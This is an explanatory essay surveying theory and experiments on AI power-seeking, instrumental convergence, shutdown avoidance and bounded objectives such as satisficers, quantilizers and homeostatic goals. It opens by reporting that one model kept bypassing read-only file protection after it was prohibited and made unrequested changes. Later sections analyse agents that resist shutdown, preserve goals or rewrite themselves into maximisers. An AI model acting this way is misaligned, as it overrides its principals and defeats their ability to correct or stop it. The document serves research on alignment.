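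Some clear differences between models don't show in the averages. In some sessions, the user only asked questions, such as how to deploy the program. Kimi K3 treated these as instructions to make changes about twice as often as the next model. In other sessions, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. After the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing this protection, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing it, but Kimi K3 continued.

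## Power-seeking and other instrumental behaviour

An agent that must maintain a target state, or that expects new ones, has a reason to protect itself. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the much broader claim that some instrumental goals would help with so many different final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom called this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. His list of such goals consists of staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these together as *power*. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these agents to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel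 at some point.

Bostrom combined this thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, according to which a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are true, people could predict some of what a very capable system would do without knowing its final goal. The prediction would be worrying because such a system might gain power at people's expense.

The instrumental convergence thesis depends on what counts as helping to achieve a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an explicit account of this. The obvious account is that a means helps with a target-state goal if it raises the probability of reaching the target, and with a reward-sum goal if it raises the expected return.

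Either form of goal can give an agent reason to seek power. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the whole planet into computers to do it. Its goal, a finished proof, is a target state. But not every target state gives an agent reason to seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or invent technology, since that would delay the milk.

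The important difference between Minsky's agent and Gallow's is whether time affects the score. Suppose an agent can spend 20 steps gathering resources, which would raise its chance of reaching its target from 90% to 99%. If its score is the probability of ever arriving, it gathers them. If it discounts its reward for arrival by a factor of 0.99 per step, the delay multiplies the reward by about 0.82, so it goes straight to the target. With a discount factor of 0.999, it gathers the resources. If each step instead subtracts 1 from its total reward, it gathers them when the penalty for failure is above about 222.

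### Permuting the rewards

The best-known formal version of the thesis comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It applies to agents that follow an optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, over many possible reward functions:

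Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [ V(s) − r(s) ].

The definition of power subtracts r(s) because the agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. In this theory, a terminal state can have a reward like any other state, and an agent that reaches it receives that reward at every step forever. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

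These averages depend on which reward functions people consider likely. To avoid that choice, Turner and colleagues take one reward function at a time and permute it, which means that they keep the same list of rewards but change which state gets which. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Three values, 10, 5 and 0, allow six permutations:

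| Value of dying | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Any three different numbers would give the same result. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. This definition includes exact ties. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a stronger version. If n different swaps can each turn every reward function that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and the results are all distinct, then at least n times as many permutations favour surviving as favour dying. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because the value of dying can be swapped with that of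 the cherry or the apple.

One of the theorems by Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor, but it requires the options that follow one action to contain an exact copy of the options that follow the other, with the same structure but different states. This demanding condition is easier to meet if the agent maximises average reward, because then only where it ends up matters. Under most reward functions, such an agent goes to the larger of two separate sets of end states, as long as the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Designers often model shutdown as a single terminal state, and an agent that avoids it can usually reach many others, so under most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward avoids shutdown.

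The theorem is only about where the agent ends up. On the way there, a robot may stop in the middle of a room, for example, as long as it doesn't stay there forever. The best policy also doesn't always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a choice in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to less power is best two thirds of the time, because gaining the extra power is usually a detour.

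The permutations also reassign the reward for being switched off, which a designer would normally set on purpose. If the designer gives the shutdown state a higher reward than any other state, an agent that maximises average reward will go there, no matter how many other end states it could reach.

### Which outcomes the goal can tell apart

Turner has illustrated the effect with a screen of pixels. In a slightly adapted version, the screen starts with four dark pixels. At the first step, the agent lights either the first pixel, which kills it and freezes the screen, or the second, which is harmless. If the agent survives, it has five more steps, and at each one it can switch any one pixel on or off or leave the screen unchanged. The screen also shows whether the agent is alive, and the final picture stays there forever.

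Dying leads to one end state, while surviving can lead to any of 2⁴ = 16 pictures. The agent can reach all 16 because it is allowed to leave the screen unchanged at a step. If it had to switch exactly one pixel at each step, the number of steps would determine whether it ended with an odd or even number of lit pixels, and it could reach only 8 pictures. If the agent's goal is one particular end state, 16 of the 17 possible targets require it to survive. If it maximises average reward and the 17 end states have different rewards, surviving is optimal under 16 out of every 17 ways of assigning those rewards to the end states, or 94%.

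A target-state goal and a reward-sum goal therefore give the same number here, but that number depends on the designer's other choices. If the target set contains 8 of the 17 end states, survival is necessary for 9/17 (53%) of the possible target sets. For the rest, the agent can reach the target set by either dying or surviving. The discount factor also matters. When it is 0, only the reward of the next state counts, so the agent compares one picture with one other picture, and half the permutations favour dying.

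The count changes much more if the goal is about histories. A utility function can give a separate value to each sequence of pictures that the agent might see. It can also depend on the agent's actions, so two histories with the same pictures but different actions can have different values. A dead agent can still press its controls, although nothing happens on the screen.

| What the goal gives values to | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Permutations that favour surviving |
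|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| Histories of pictures | 1 | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 99.97% |
| Histories of pictures and actions | 3,125 | 3,125 | 50% |

If there were 49 later steps instead of five, the number of possible histories of pictures after surviving would have 35 digits, while the number of end states would still be 16. Goals that take actions into account would produce no tendency to survive, however long the run lasted. An agent with a randomly chosen goal of that kind would seem to an observer to act at random.

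The world is the same in all three rows, but the results differ because every swap in the proof exchanges the values of two outcomes that the goal can score differently. A branch with more such outcomes has more places where the highest value can fall. A reward-sum goal that uses average reward must give the same score to any two histories with the same end state, which rules out most goals about histories of pictures. It therefore produces a weaker tendency than an unrestricted goal about those histories.

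The tendency can reverse depending on what the goal assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which the player starts at the top of a ladder with five possible actions and dies unless it climbs down. If the goal assigns values to the first action, at least four times as many permutations of those values favour the other four actions as favour climbing down, so the player usually dies. If the goal instead assigns values to the states where the player may end up, most permutations favour climbing down.

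### Coherence arguments

An older dispute is whether capable agents must have the kind of goals that make them seek power. Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because an agent that did not could be manipulated into a sure loss, and optimisation would remove that weakness. Philosophers call this a *coherence argument*, and the manipulation a *money pump*.

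The delivery robot that follows the majority preference of three users can be manipulated in this way. It prefers the desk to the shelf, the shelf to the door and the door to the desk. Suppose it will use 1% of its battery to move a parcel to a spot it prefers. It moves the parcel from the desk to the door, then to the shelf, then back to the desk, using 3% of its battery in total.

This is a loss only if the parcel's location and the remaining charge are all that matter. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, has replied that if utility can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer can restate the agent's policy as a goal, as with the cost (u + kx)² for the thermostat, so even a robot that only twitches counts as a perfect maximiser.

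The money-pump argument must therefore also assume that the agent's preferences are mainly about later states of the world. Training might make this true, because results are often easier to score than actions. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. But companies have good reasons to want agents that respect rules about how they act. A trading agent could make the trade a profit-maximiser would make whenever that trade is legal, and otherwise make no trade. Its preferences over histories would be consistent, so it could meet the argument's coherence requirement without doing everything possible to increase profit.

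Shah's reply shows that avoiding sure losses isn't enough to make an agent seek power, but it doesn't show that useful agents will be harmless. People build agents to get results, and nobody would buy a robot that only twitches. Whether useful agents seek power then depends on which preferences training and customers' choices produce, and we can't work that out from the money pump argument.

### Power over final outcomes

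The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that rewards add up over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops this assumption. Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and only the final outcome has a utility. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts that the argument from sure losses justifies it.

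Each position in the tree offers the agent a set of lotteries over outcomes, one for every strategy it could follow from there. More power means a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose utilities come from an unknown process that meets three conditions. The process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. How well power predicts the agent's choice between two positions, X and Y, depends on what "wider" means:

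| X gives more power than Y if | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | more often than Y |
| all of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range | always |
| X offers a relabelled copy of all Y's lotteries and more | at least as often as Y |
| a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's range | more often than Y |

Relabelling lotteries means swapping outcomes in all of them in the same way, like permuting rewards. Survival usually fits the top row of the table, because an agent that stays in operation could do nothing and get roughly the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Free information also fits, at least in the sense that it never takes a lottery away, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or computing power may fit the second row if it makes the agent better at everything. When all of Y's lotteries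 lie strictly inside X's range, the agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach X.

Real choices rarely fit either of the top two rows, because most options close off something that another option leaves open. Relabelling allows more comparisons but makes some less informative. Suppose that Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). X's first lottery is Y's with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and its second is an extra option. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 always chooses Y, and one with the opposite preference always chooses X, so the extra option doesn't make X more popular.

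Tarsney also proves that some positions can't be ranked at all. Suppose that there are ten outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. If the agent has a target set and maximises the probability of reaching it, its best chances are:

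| Target set | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
| nine of the ten outcomes | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| one of the ten outcomes | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that would accept almost any outcome wants the power to prevent the worst one, while an agent with a narrow target wants the power to bring that target about. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose X or Y therefore depends on how demanding agents tend to be, which Tarsney's three conditions do not specify. No complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case.

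This matters less if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and one that comes close would be nearly as attractive. If future AI agents instead face many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good options, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less about what they will do.

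### An agent with random desires

Gallow also looks at agents with random goals, but finds less support for Bostrom's list. In Gallow's argument, each way the world could turn out has a score for how well it satisfies the desires of a superintelligence called Sia. The scores are random and independent, with the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. For any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds for any one-off decision, including one between gathering resources and dancing.

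Decisions with more acts or several stages can still favour some choices:

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages the scores of many worlds, so its expected score is less likely to be the highest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%, and the most predictable act has the highest.
- Sia often has a reason to keep its desires. Suppose that it can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and then be sure to take a. These are three different worlds, and two of them are open to Sia only if it keeps its desires. If their scores follow the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.
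- Sia leans towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose that it can take one of five prizes, which come up one per day, and that taking a prize ends the game. If the five scores follow the same distribution, it lets the first prize go 80% of the time.

Turner and colleagues found this lean towards keeping later choices open, but Gallow points out that it isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. If Sia commits itself to a plan at the start, it will probably play, because only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with roulette. The safe option leaves nothing more to decide, as dying did in the pixel world.

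Gallow concludes that these leanings only weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals.

Critics object that an even chance of preferring either of two acts doesn't count against the thesis. In the pixel world, an agent is as likely to prefer dying to any one way of surviving as the reverse, yet 94% of permutations favour surviving, because the agent picks the best of 16 ways to survive. Likewise, most of the best plans could begin with "improve technology" even if Sia were equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This objection seems right, although Gallow's result about later choices already allows for the effect. Critics also object to the assumption that worlds are scored independently,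 since an agent that values one world highly will probably value similar worlds highly too. Gallow answers that anyone who calls power-seeking likely must have some distribution of desires in mind, and asks them to say which.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe needs more than the claim that most goals favour keeping options open. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it needs the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily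 try to destroy all their rivals.

Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the stronger claim. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would also gather resources at the expense of others. An agent could avoid shutdown without taking over the world, and the position it values might be one that lets it save whales.

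Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the pixel world, lighting the first pixel might lead to any of 1,000 end states, in each of which the agent counts a different number of sheep. Dreamland would then contain 1,000 of the 1,016 single-state targets. By the theorem's logic, 98% of permutations would favour going there, and designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent wouldn't care how many sheep it counted, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents would do.

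This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast. A defender can reply that the differences between the things a surviving agent could do matter for many goals, while differences in the number of sheep do not. But this reply depends on a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have, which the permutations were supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. If someone gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her, that isn't luck, because their upbringing and ability to learn made the opposite values unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things they could do creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad expects training to shape capable AI systems in a similar way. As evidence,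 Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent, though it suggests that training didn't give it random values.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be random or close to it, but adds that the exact odds may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

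The original theorem covers only optimal policies, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that permuting a decision procedure's inputs can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to a larger one. A procedure that always picks the outcome with the most utility is retargetable, and so is a simple learning program that tries actions and then repeats the one with the highest estimated reward, but a procedure that always takes the same action is not. Turner's own doubts are about the link between reward and goals. In 2022 Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim at reward, an argument that Turner and Tadepalli also note. In 2023 Turner added a note to an essay that had extended the original theorems beyond MDPs, calling the essay technically correct but practically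 irrelevant to alignment because it treated reward functions as if they were the goals of trained agents.

The retargetability theorem avoids part of this problem, since it assumes only that changing the training reward changes what the trained agent does. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, because designers want systems they can direct to many different tasks. But "most" still refers to permutations of the reward function, including many that no designer would use.

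## Satisficing and goals with an upper limit

The best-known power-seeking theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best option, so an agent that settles for a good enough one might seem safer. The economist Herbert Simon described settling for a good enough option in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), with people and firms in mind. He saw no evidence that people facing complex decisions work out the value and probability of every outcome, as economic theory assumed.

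Simon's alternative is an *aspiration level*, which separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might count any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. Each outcome then has a value of 1 or 0, as in a target-state goal. The seller takes the first option they find whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions from which the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. Looking for a good move instead of the best one required examining fewer than 100 lines.

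One objection is that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller can't compare them. The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An AI agent built this way might therefore keep raising its standard as it became more capable, so an aspiration level isn't necessarily an upper limit.

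A seller who takes the first acceptable offer may be maximising. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and has to accept whatever comes on day 3. Waiting for day 3 is worth $15,000 on average, so on day 2 the seller should refuse only an offer of $12,000. Reaching day 2 is then worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000, so on day 1 the seller should hold out for $18,000. Taking the first offer that meets these minimums gives the highest possible expected price.

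Simon points out that setting the prices this way requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. Most sellers instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reached a similar view in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research. When people know the probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than optimising, but it can be highly effective when they don't.

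### Three meanings of satisficing

People who write about AI agents use "satisficing" for at least three different rules:

- *Stopping at the first acceptable option.* The agent examines options in some order and takes the first one that meets its standard.
- *Capped utility.* Utility rises up to a threshold and is flat above it, and the agent maximises its expected value.
- *Chance of success.* The agent maximises the probability of meeting the threshold, as it would with a target-state goal.

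Suppose an agent wants 10 paperclips and has three plans:

| Plan | Expected number | Expected number if only 10 count | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| 80% chance of 10, otherwise none | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| 10% chance of 1,000, otherwise none | 100 | 1 | 10% |

An agent with capped utility takes the 9 paperclips, and one that maximises its chance of success takes the 80% chance of 10. An agent that accepts the first plan with an expected number of at least 10 paperclips takes the long shot at 1,000, as an ordinary maximiser would.

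The last two rules on the list are forms of maximising. They limit how much value the agent can obtain, but the agent still picks whichever plan gets closest to that limit. Only the stopping rule lets an agent pass over a better plan, and the agent's choice then depends on the order in which it considers plans. If the first plan that meets the standard is harmful, the agent takes it.

The stopping rule doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown either. In the world of four pixels, dying led to one end state and surviving led to 16. If an agent picks at random among the end states that meet its standard, it picks each of the 17 equally often when averaged over all permutations of the states' values. It therefore survives 94% of the time, as the maximiser did.

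### Why a limited target may not limit effort

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make exactly one million paperclips. If the agent maximises its probability of success, it always has a reason to keep checking after it has made them, because it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. The tutoring program that can't stop testing its student has the same problem.

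Suppose that success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure of it. Each time the agent recounts and fixes any mistake it finds, its doubt falls by a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.001, then to 0.0001. The recounts are therefore worth 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and so on. These amounts never reach zero, so the agent never stops recounting if doing so has no downside.

If each recount costs 0.001, the agent makes one and stops, because another would gain only 0.0009. The target is the same in both cases, so the limit comes entirely from the cost:

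| Cost of a recount | Recounts | Doubt when the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | endless | never stops |
| 0.00001 | 3 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Discounting can have the same effect. If each recount delays the reward by one step, the agent again makes one recount with a discount factor of 0.999 and none with a factor of 0.99.

Whether a recount is worthwhile also depends on how utility changes below the threshold. Suppose the agent gets a millionth of a point for each paperclip up to a million, and a miscount would leave it ten short. A 1% chance of a miscount then lowers its expected utility by only 0.01 × 10 / 1,000,000, or one ten-millionth of a point. If each recount subtracts 0.001 points, even one isn't worth making.

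A penalty also restrains the agent only if it covers the harm the agent would do. If the agent is 99% certain that it has met its goal, it will never accept a penalty above 0.01 for further checks, because 0.01 is the most it could gain. But if turning a neighbouring factory into a counting machine would remove the doubt, and the designer's penalty covers only the electricity, at 0.002, the agent will do it.

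A threshold also doesn't limit an agent's effort when something threatens to push its score below that threshold. A discussion in *Defining a proper satisficer* describes a hypothetical satisficer facing a rival that wants the satisficer's score to be as low as possible. The satisficer does little while its score is high enough, but it uses everything it has against the rival once the rival makes the threshold hard to meet.

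Telling a language model that searching has a cost may not be enough to make it stop at an adequate result. *SimulCost* (2026) asks models to choose settings for physics simulations and tells them that every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an adequate result early on but kept searching for the "optimal solution". They also found the opposite mistake, in which a model stopped as soon as the simulation gave a stable answer and so missed settings with a lower cost.

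### Whether satisficers turn into maximisers

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that satisficing may be unstable. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to a threshold. A maximiser of the same utility generally obtains at least as much of it, in expectation, as a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise the agent for being a maximiser. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may therefore be an easier way to reach the threshold than working out a complicated plan.

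One reply to Armstrong gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 and can turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too few. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, she will turn down the 9 for 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9 and meets the threshold.

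If Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, she wouldn't need to rewrite anything, because "turn down the 9" has an expected value of 9 and is therefore acceptable. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. A satisficer and a maximiser can still differ when the threshold is lower. If Sally needed only 8.4, both strategies would be acceptable and her choice would depend on how she breaks ties.

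Other critics say that the threshold is in the wrong place. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is 10. If its utility is capped at 9, that gamble is worth almost nothing. The capped agent has no reason to become a paperclip maximiser, because such a maximiser would give up 9 certain paperclips for the gamble. Armstrong accepts this, but answers that the capped agent is already a maximiser of its capped utility. Such an agent might also count its paperclips forever.

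Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer will choose it. The word "want" in the title is too strong if a satisficer has no preference among acceptable options. Still, a designer who hopes to rely on satisficing needs to rule the option out, which is hard. Even a satisficer that can't edit its own program could build a separate maximiser, which might keep working long after the satisficer had what it needed. A cap doesn't prevent this, because the capped agent loses nothing when the maximiser makes too many paperclips.

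A designer might also require that the expected utility never fall below the threshold again. Armstrong points out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since no new information could then lower its estimate.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) addresses scores that leave something out by limiting how hard an agent searches for a high score. The abstract in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

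The designer starts with a *base distribution*, a reasonably safe probability distribution over plans, such as the distribution of plans human traders would follow. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability.

This gives a bound on expected harm. Write B(a) for the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and harm is never negative, then

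Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, and the designer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful. The quantilizer also gets the highest expected utility compatible with this guarantee. A bound that holds for every possible kind of harm requires Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for each plan. Under that constraint, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the top plans as much probability as it can, as the quantilizer does.

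Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely trading plans, that they earn $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $1,000, and that the two most profitable ones crash the market:

| Fraction q | Plans kept | Average profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | $950.50 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10 | $995.50 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 1 | $1,000 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the agent obtains most of the available profit and avoids a crash 98% of the time, while with q = 0.001 it is a maximiser. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that the designer can adjust q to match the risk they are willing to take.

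The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human traders cause a disaster once in 10,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one once in 10. The bound also covers only a single choice. If an agent makes a new choice every day and each has a 2% chance of causing a crash, it has an 87% chance of causing at least one crash over 100 days. The designer can instead apply the rule to one plan for the whole period, but then needs a base distribution over very long plans.

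Quantilizers have a more basic problem with difficult tasks. If only one plan in a million achieves something, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to be likely to achieve it, and the bound then allows a million times the base harm. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people could already do reasonably well. All of this applies to both forms of goal, since plans can be ranked by their chance of reaching a target or by their expected return.

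### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed *aspiration-based agents*, which aim for a particular expected value instead of the highest one. Suppose one policy is worth 80 on average and another 160. An agent that aims for 100 can choose the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 160 = 100. By contrast, a satisficer as Armstrong defines it accepts any expected value above its threshold, so one with a threshold of 100 may still choose the policy worth 160.

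Choosing between two extreme policies at random can be a terrible way to hit an average. If the task were to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, the agent could toss a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore have the agent look for moderate actions along the way:

1. Using the Bellman equation, the agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could get from each state and each action. Together they give a feasible range.
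2. It picks one action that can deliver its current aspiration or something lower, and one that can deliver the aspiration or something higher, and mixes them so that the average is right.
3. When it arrives in a new state, it sets its new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's range.

If the agent's model of the world is accurate, this achieves the desired average exactly whenever it lies in the starting state's feasible range.

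In one example, an agent goes out to buy apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The feasible range for the expected number of apples is therefore 3 to 6 if it walks and 2 to 4 if it takes public transport.

Suppose the aspiration is 3 apples. If the agent walks, it buys one pack and always comes home with 3. If it takes public transport, 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, so at the market it aims for 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, by tossing a fair coin to choose between one pack and two. Overall, it ends up with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with probability 1/3. Both ways give an average of 3.

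Many policies can usually meet an aspiration, whereas maximising typically leaves only one. The designers want to use that freedom to choose safer policies, using criteria such as how much the agent changes its surroundings or how variable its results are. The choice depends mostly on these criteria, because an agent can get an average of 3 apples by walking or by taking public transport, and it can meet a target average temperature with a mild climate or with a coin toss between two disasters. An agent with an inaccurate model of the world can also miss its aspiration badly.

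The approach also requires a hand-written decision procedure, kept separate from what the agent has learned about the world. This rules out agents that consist of one large trained network, as language-model agents largely do. A designer can give such an agent an aspiration in words, but the proof does not guarantee that the agent will aim for it.

### Homeostatic objectives

A *homeostatic objective* penalises both too much and too little of something, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. The name comes from biology, where a body has to keep quantities such as its temperature and water content within certain limits. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that such objectives give an AI agent less incentive to take extreme actions, because beyond some point more of the same thing does harm.

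A homeostatic objective, which penalizes a surplus as well as a shortage, fixes one weakness of capped utility. An agent whose utility is capped at one million paperclips is indifferent between one million and two million, so it may leave its machines running or build a helper that never stops. Under a homeostatic objective, the extra million lowers the agent's score, which gives it a reason to turn the machines off. But the agent can still be unsure of the count, and if checking carries no penalty, it will recount forever to rule out both a shortage and a surplus. An agent that has to stay within its limits indefinitely also has a reason to protect itself, just like an agent that earns reward for staying at its target.

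People and animals have to keep several quantities in range at once, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Drinking more doesn't help someone who is starving. If a designer scores an agent by adding up its amounts of food and water, an agent that ignores one of them can get the same score as an agent that balances the two.

For goods without a natural upper limit, such as money, Pihlakas suggests *diminishing returns*, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent can collect a total of 1,000 units of two goods, and its score is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Collecting only one good scores √1,000 ≈ 31.6, while collecting 500 of each scores 2 × √500 ≈ 44.7. If the score were the plain sum of the amounts, both would score 1,000. Either kind of objective is still a number for the agent to maximise, like the thermostat's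 cost written as a reward.

### Testing language models on bounded objectives

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models respect limits like these over a long run. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model read the current levels and its latest rewards, and answered with how much to consume or harvest. There were four kinds of task:

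- *One homeostatic objective*: keep a level near its target while random changes push it up and down.
- *Two homeostatic objectives*: do the same for two independent levels.
- *Two harvests*: divide up to 10 units per step between two goods with diminishing returns.
- *Sustainability*: harvest potatoes that grow back more slowly if few are left.

Both models largely succeeded with a single homeostatic objective. With two objectives, they often did well at first, then consumed more and more of one resource. They made a similar mistake with the two harvests. A hint about the benefit of balancing the goods helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. On the sustainability task, one model harvested too little and the other too much, though the potatoes didn't run out.

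These are four of the failed runs:

| Task and model | Early behaviour | Later behaviour | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two homeostatic objectives, GPT-4o mini | both levels close to target | from step 42, usually adds 3 or 4 units of B per step | B is 227 above target |
| Two homeostatic objectives, GPT-4o mini | B already 287 above target by step 28 | from step 31, takes 15 units of B, then 20, 25 and so on up to 325, with a few breaks | B is 10,978 above target |
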